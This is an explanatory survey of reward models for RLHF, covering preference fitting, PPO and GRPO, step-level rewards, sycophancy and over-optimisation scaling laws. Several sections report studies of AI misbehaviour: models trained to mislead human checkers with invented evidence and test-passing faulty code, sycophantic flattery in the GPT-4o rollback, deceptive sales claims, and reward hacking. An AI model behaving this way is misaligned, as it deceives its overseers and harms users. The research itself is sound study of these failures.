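# Reward models as stand-ins for human preferences, and step-level rewards for reasoning models

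## How does a reward model come to stand in for human judgement?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like that answer. Developers use it to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The language model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because developers train the policy to raise it in the hope that the answers will also come closer to what people want.

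The whole arrangement is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it as one of three methods that developers now combine after a model's initial training on text. The other two are imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result. For models that write out their reasoning, researchers have also built reward models that score each step.

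### Why people cannot score every answer

Reinforcement learning requires many scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a run of 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Programs scored these answers, since the questions had checkable solutions. At one answer a minute, people would have needed about 89,000 hours, or a little over a year for forty full-time staff. Even that pace is optimistic, because answers could run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The policy also produced its answers in batches of 8,192, so training would have stopped after each batch until the staff had scored it.

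Programs can't check most of what people want from an assistant, such as a clear summary or a tactful refusal, though most people recognise these when they see them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced the same problem with simulated robots and Atari games. They asked people to compare a small sample of behaviour, trained a network on the answers, and used it to score everything else. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds a pair. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time, without anyone demonstrating the backflip or defining it in a formula.

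Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a policy against it. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. About a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter version's advantage over imitation came from its summaries being longer.

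Two years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers submitted, producing InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From demonstrations to a score

InstructGPT is a useful example because most later pipelines keep its order of steps. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI therefore had about 40 contractors write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

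Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual reasons for not just writing more examples: good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

The labellers therefore supplied comparisons next, ranking between four and nine model-written answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. One ranking yields a lot of data, since four answers form six pairs and nine form 36, but those pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training examples) in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

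To build the reward model itself, they took the fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. What remains is to make that number agree with the rankings. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

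> P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Christiano and colleagues compare reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a predicted preference of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

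Training then adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

> loss = −log P(the person prefers the answer they in fact chose)

If the chosen answer leads by 1 point, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If it trails by 1 point, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. If labellers split 73 to 27 on many similar pairs, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, so the gap reflects how often people choose one answer over the other.

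Under the plain formula, a labeller should almost never pick the worse of two answers whose scores are far apart, but tired people misclick however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would fit the comparisons equally well, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The comparisons also don't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to the scores for another. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

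### What the policy is trained to maximise

Once the reward model is trained, its scores replace human labels. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the policy answered about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is only a fit to a limited sample. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from the fine-tuned policy that training started from, so the score is least trustworthy on text unlike that policy's. The usual objective charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

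> maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical policies are 0 nats apart. The coefficient β sets how heavily the reward is penalized for this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text that the reward model was trained on, and to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

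This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Writing π₀ for the starting policy, x for the prompt and y for an answer, the best possible policy is

> π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective. It becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and π*, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same. The ideal policy is thus the starting policy reweighted, with every answer's probability multiplied by an amount that grows exponentially with its score.

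Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which are equally likely at the start and whose rewards differ by one point. With β = 1, the better answer's weight relative to the other grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its probability rises to 73%. This matches the Bradley-Terry probability, so the policy gives the better answer as often as the reward model predicts a person would choose it. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the better answer's probability exceeds 99.9%. The divergence from the starting policy is 0.11 nats with β = 1 and 0.69 nats with β = 0.1.

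The same arithmetic applies to rare answers. When β = 1, an answer that the starting policy would produce once in a million tries needs a reward about 14 points higher than that of a near-certain answer to become equally likely. When β = 0.1, it needs a reward about 1.4 points higher.

Nobody can apply the formula directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward and noticed that Z(x) cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. This let them fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, is a common alternative to the pipeline above. Developers who do keep a reward model need some procedure for raising the scores it gives the policy's answers.

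### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

Best-of-n involves no training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Each request therefore takes n answers' worth of computing. Selecting the highest-scoring answer changes how likely each answer is to appear, so best-of-n behaves like a new policy. Researchers usually estimate its divergence from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this estimate can be far too high. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

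Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, changes the policy itself. It relies on an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better things turned out after a given token than expected before it. The expectation comes from another network, the value function, which predicts the eventual score from the text so far. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. Once a token's probability has changed by more than about 20% in the favoured direction, changing it further in that round doesn't improve the objective. This limit, called clipping, gave an average score of 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best result 1. Without clipping or any other restraint on the changes, the average was −0.39,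 worse than not training at all.

A language model's value function is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to learn what every token is worth even though the reward model scores only the finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removes the value function by using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a quarter of the answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, so a correct first step in a failed solution is penalised as much as the mistake that follows it. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy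 learns nothing from the question.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model has shrunk over time. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient at 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* at 0.001, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which takes its rewards from a program, omits the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that optimising against a learned reward model beyond some point, whether by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, makes the answers worse by the standard that the score represents.

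### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

The rewards described so far cover a whole answer, but when a model writes out its reasoning, as in mathematics, a reward can also cover individual steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) define a step as one line of the solution, with the final answer on the last line. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to write one step per line so that software could separate the steps. Because steps are defined by layout, one step may contain a trivial remark or a whole argument.

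One of the problems in Lightman and colleagues' data runs as follows. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5; what is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a policy slips in the algebra and arrives at 7. Here is how the definitions of Uesato and colleagues would label its lines for training two kinds of reward model:

| Line of the solution | Outcome label | Process label |
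| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the numerator x. | incorrect | correct |
| The denominator is 3x − 7. | incorrect | correct |
| So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | incorrect | correct |
| So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | incorrect | correct |
| So 5x = 6x − 7. | incorrect | incorrect |
| So x = 7. | incorrect | incorrect |

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from the left-hand labels, which depend only on whether the final answer matches the known one. It can still give a score after every line, which estimates the chance that a solution that begins this way will end in the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from the right-hand labels, and its score estimates whether the work so far is correct. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake and counted every line from there on as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues trained on the labels only up to the first mistake.

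To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues used the ORM's prediction at the last token. For the PRM, they multiplied the probabilities of all the steps, so one step rated 0.1 limits the whole solution's score to at most 0.1.

A verifiable reward comes from a program, not a learned model. For the fraction problem, the program compares 7 with 14 and returns 0. *DeepSeek-R1* describes such rewards for mathematics, where the final answer must appear in a set format, and for programming, where the code must pass prepared tests. For open-ended requests, the same project used learned reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of human labellers.

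Programs can check intermediate steps as well as final answers. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a program checks individual operations against declared rules, whereas a PRM predicts whether a step is sound. The choice of which parts of an answer to reward is separate from the choice of whether a network predicts the reward or a program computes it.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, use the same notation for outcome and step rewards. With an outcome reward, every token except the last receives zero. With step rewards, the last token of each step receives that step's score, and the policy is trained to maximise the sum. *DeepSeekMath* uses step scores in GRPO by normalising them across the group, then giving each token an advantage equal to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.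 If three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, their tokens receive advantages of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. The tokens in the two good steps are therefore penalised too, though less than those in the bad step.

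## What does a reward model capture of human preferences, and what does it miss?

On ordinary pairs of answers, a reward model agrees with a human labeller about as often as a second labeller would. That makes it a usable stand-in, but its score still differs from what people want for three reasons. The model mispredicts some labels. The labels record what somebody picked, often in a hurry, which may not be what is best for them. Each answer gets a single score, however much people disagree about it.

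### Reward models and their labels

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so no reward model can match every label. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Their reward models predicted those labellers' choices 72% of the time, and the choices of labellers who had supplied no training data 70% of the time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported an accuracy of about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model from Anthropic.

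People agree less on matters of taste. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three people annotate each of 350 creative-writing examples and discarded those on which the annotators disagreed, which left 207. This makes the test cleaner but removes the cases in which different people want different things, so accuracy on the remaining examples overstates how well the reward model captures human preferences.

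Another way round the problem is to test on questions where one answer is better by some outside standard. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use 1,865 prompts, most of which come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. They tested more than 100 reward models. The best average was 84.1, from an 8-billion-parameter model by the developer Skywork, and it hides a wide spread:

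| Domain | What the better answer does | Score of the top model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focus | stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Safety | complies or refuses as a rubric requires | 96.7 |
| Factuality | avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Ties | is one of several right answers | 81.2 |
| Maths | reaches the right result | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |

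The ties domain contains requests with several right answers, such as "name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right answer, such as red, over another, such as green. Scores are lowest on constraints that Malik and colleagues check with programs, which suggests using a program instead of a reward model wherever one exists.

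A reward model's benchmark score tracks its performance closely in best-of-n sampling, but much less closely in PPO training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. With PPO, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and a reward model built from a different base model than the policy often did badly whatever its score. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores went with worse policies.

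In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic setting to study how a reward model's accuracy relates to the performance of a policy optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn stood in for the human, so its score was the gold reward (the quantity that a proxy stands in for), and the other nine served as proxies. For every pairing, they measured how much of the possible improvement in gold reward a policy achieved when optimised against the proxy. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. For PPO on maths prompts alone, it was 0.15.

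Accuracy would be a better guide if a reward model's errors were random. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward and the noise both normally distributed, accuracy determines how much gold reward rises with proxy reward on average. At 75% accuracy, each extra point of proxy reward among the starting policy's answers goes with half a point of gold reward on average. Some of the pairings in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* were far from this relationship, so their errors were not all of that kind. A reward model that errs at random can have the same accuracy as one that overrates every long answer, but a policy can learn to exploit only the second model's errors.

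A reward model's accuracy also doesn't show how it arrives at its choices. A model that outputs only a number gives no reasons, but some developers use a language model as the judge and have it write its reasons before its verdict. Wang and colleagues compared such reasons with those of human experts. They took pairs of answers for which experts had explained their preference in writing, split each explanation into three to seven points, and had 19 language models choose an answer and list five reasons. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' points.

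In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly chose the second of two answers. The expert preferred it partly because the first answer never named the product and exceeded the limit, and o3 identified both faults. o3-mini instead favored the second answer for its emoji and its heading, which described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of the ads in either answer.

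The 40% figure doesn't mean that 60% of the reasoning was wrong, because a list of five reasons can omit an expert's point and still be sound. The training results are stronger evidence. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge only on whether its verdicts were right, the share of human reasons it recovered fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also found many right verdicts with flawed critiques, but few right answers with invalid reasoning in mathematics. Guessing between two answers gives the right verdict half the time, whereas invalid reasoning seldom produces the right number.

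### Labels and people's interests

A reward model that predicted every label perfectly would still reproduce the labellers' biases. The best-documented example is a preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to open questions, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and preferences that a language model generated. On the human-labelled set, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on the human-labelled set, compared with 53% on the Stack Exchange set and 27% on the machine-labelled set.

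They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On questions from the human-labelled set, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. These judges may also favour longer answers.

The labels explain only part of the reward model's preference for longer answers. In the human-labelled set, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, a slight preference that may be reasonable, since longer answers can contain more information. But the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Most pairs gave the model little basis for choosing, and its confident predictions, including its confident mistakes, mostly favoured the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter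 answers won equally often, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Labellers also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant seeks approval in this way at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a simple formula to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of being chosen, and no single feature changed those chances by more than about 6 percentage points. The formula was right 71.3% of the time, almost as often as the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

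Agreement is often the right response, though, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic collection from which Sharma and colleagues had drawn their pairs, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. It was 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

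Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims, which weakens the idea that human feedback simply teaches flattery. But when a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when people prefer agreement because the claims are valid, a model trained on their choices can learn that agreement is rewarded in general. The findings on length were similar.

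Habits such as these are visible to anyone who looks for them. Errors that the labeller can't see are harder to deal with. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks and then had people check the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The models became barely more accurate, but people approved of their work more often and accepted many more of their mistakes:

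| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering models already invented evidence before training, but afterwards the invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed the three to five tests that the students wrote.

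The programming result is especially informative because the proxy was good by the usual standard, agreement with human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had noticed that people check programs with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, close to the 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's. True correctness predicted the ratings less well, with a correlation of only 0.49, so fitting the ratings more closely would not have helped. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so careful experts might catch more errors. But much of the feedback developers collect comes from people who spend even less time on it.

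IBM Think describes a related Stanford experiment in which language models competed for the approval of a simulated audience and learned from the winning texts. Sales performance rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14%, even though the models were told to stick to the facts. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, so the result is better evidence about automated judges than about people.

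In the best-known case, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed this reward and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included new ways of using memory and fresher data.

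OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and other tests of its behaviour looked good, though none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that no single default could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

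### One score for many people

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B to the same prompt. Sixty mildly prefer A, which is worth 1 point more to them than B. Forty strongly prefer B, which is worth 5 points more to them than A. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

> r(A) − r(B) = log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

The score gap reflects which answer the majority prefers and how large that majority is, but not how strong people's preferences are. Averaged over all 100 people, B is worth 1.4 points more than A (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1), yet the reward model ranks A higher. The gap also doesn't show that people are split into two camps. It would be the same if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and each picked A six times out of ten.

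Training can then produce a policy that nearly always gives the same answer, even when the population is divided. If A and B start out equally likely and the divergence penalty is weak (β = 0.1), the odds in favour of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The forty people who strongly prefer B then get it less than 2% of the time.

Comparisons can recover some of the lost information about how strongly people feel if people choose inconsistently. If they choose as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the sixty follow their mild preference only 73% of the time, while the forty follow their strong one more than 99% of the time. A then wins only 44% of the comparisons, and B's fitted reward is 0.24 higher. Whether the minority's strong feelings count therefore depends on how often the majority picks against its own mild preference, which is an odd way to decide whose wishes prevail.

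A reward model's ranking of two answers also depends on which other answers are in the data. If the developer adds an answer C that everyone likes less than B, the sixty might rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty B, C, A. Everyone again picks the answer they prefer, and each pair appears equally often. A still beats B by 60 to 40, and it beats C by the same margin. But B wins every comparison with C, so the fitted scores put B first, 0.31 above A. The reward model would predict that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. This ranking is defensible, since forty people put A last, but the developer reversed the order of A and B by choosing which answers to show labellers, without anyone changing their mind.

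*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the single score as a lossy compression of diverse, context-dependent values. Personalisation, which OpenAI promised more of after the GPT-4o episode, could help by telling the model who is asking, but it can also make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 language models.

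*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even if developers could measure them perfectly. A preference leaves out the values behind it. Someone who picks a blunt answer over a gentle one may care about honesty or may just be short of time, but the recorded comparison is the same. Some values may also have no common scale, and then no single number can rank the answers. A theory of satisfying preferences also doesn't explain which preferences deserve to be satisfied, for example when an angry user wants encouragement to act rashly. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

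The usual reply is that, in practice, someone still has to find out whether a particular answer meets the standard, and comparisons are among the easiest evidence to collect, for the reasons Liu, Shi and Sun give. A written standard would also leave much to judgement, and people would disagree about what it requires.

One can accept this defence of comparisons as evidence and still reject preferences as the goal. Developers could ask labellers which answer a good assistant would give, rather than which one they like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such framing may be one reason Community Alignment differs from Chatbot Arena, although the two also drew on different people and different conversations. Developers can also build a standard into the reward with rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. OpenAI was already doing some of this in 2025. Its reward signals covered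 both whether users liked answers and whether the answers followed its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI still had to decide how much each signal should count, and it said the April update upset that balance.

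## How far can a policy be optimised against a reward model before it gets worse?

Optimising a policy against a reward model usually makes its answers better at first and worse later, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call the later phase over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the divergence penalty, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose. The learned reward was still a better target than ROUGE, an older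 formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

Researchers need many such measurements to find out what moves the peak, and each one requires many human comparisons because neighbouring policies differ so little. Nearly all later studies have therefore used a model in place of the human judges, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes.

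### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. Policies generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model.

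They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimisation. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation over the starting policy's average.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures how far a policy has moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root behaves more like an ordinary distance than the divergence does. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers. Raising one answer's probability from 50% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and raising it to 70% gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The square roots are 0.14 and 0.29, so d roughly doubles when the shift in probability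 doubles. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gold reward rose and then fell as d increased, and Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method:

> best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
>
> reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward. The coefficient α determines how fast R rises, and β determines how fast further optimisation reduces those gains. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of the same name.) Both coefficients are fitted to the curves, and their values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

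For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a divergence of 6.25 nats, which by the usual estimate corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold reward returns to zero at 25 nats.

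| Answers per prompt (n) | Divergence in nats | Gold reward with α = 1, β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

With these coefficients, four answers give more than half of the greatest possible gain, and sixteen give almost 80% of it. The gain peaks at about 1,400 answers, but going on to 60,000 loses only 7% of it. It would take about 200 billion answers to one prompt to lose all of it, and nobody is going to generate that many. A developer who uses too many answers in best-of-n will therefore mostly waste computing long before doing serious harm.

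A formula with two free coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves after the fact, so it matters that Gao and colleagues also tested their best-of-n formula on new data. They chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, which is a weaker test because they had not fixed the formula before collecting the later data.

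The reinforcement-learning law peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at 20 nats with a gold reward of 1.8, and the gain disappears at 148 nats. The peak's location is very sensitive to β. Cutting β by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. The same proportional cut in the best-of-n law would move its peak by only 31%.

The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope there finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse.

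Divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. PPO took far more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and then to decline. This may be partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without changing either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n, but eventually reached a higher gold reward. A rule such as "stop at 6 nats" therefore means little without the method it applies to.

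### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models raised the peak gold reward. With the policy and the data held fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly as the logarithm of its parameter count. For PPO, α could be the same for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak gold reward from the reward model's size.

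This benefit continues when the reward model is larger than the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model and smaller language models as judges. Each judge read two stories and picked the better one. The policies learned by online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to label. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a best gold rating of 1,488 Elo points with a judge of the same size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge, when the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

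More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, Gao and colleagues' proxies did little better than chance, whatever their size. New data helped more than repeated passes over the same data. A proxy that always guesses has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

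Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, even though a more capable policy could plausibly find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, having started from a better position. They tried only these two sizes.

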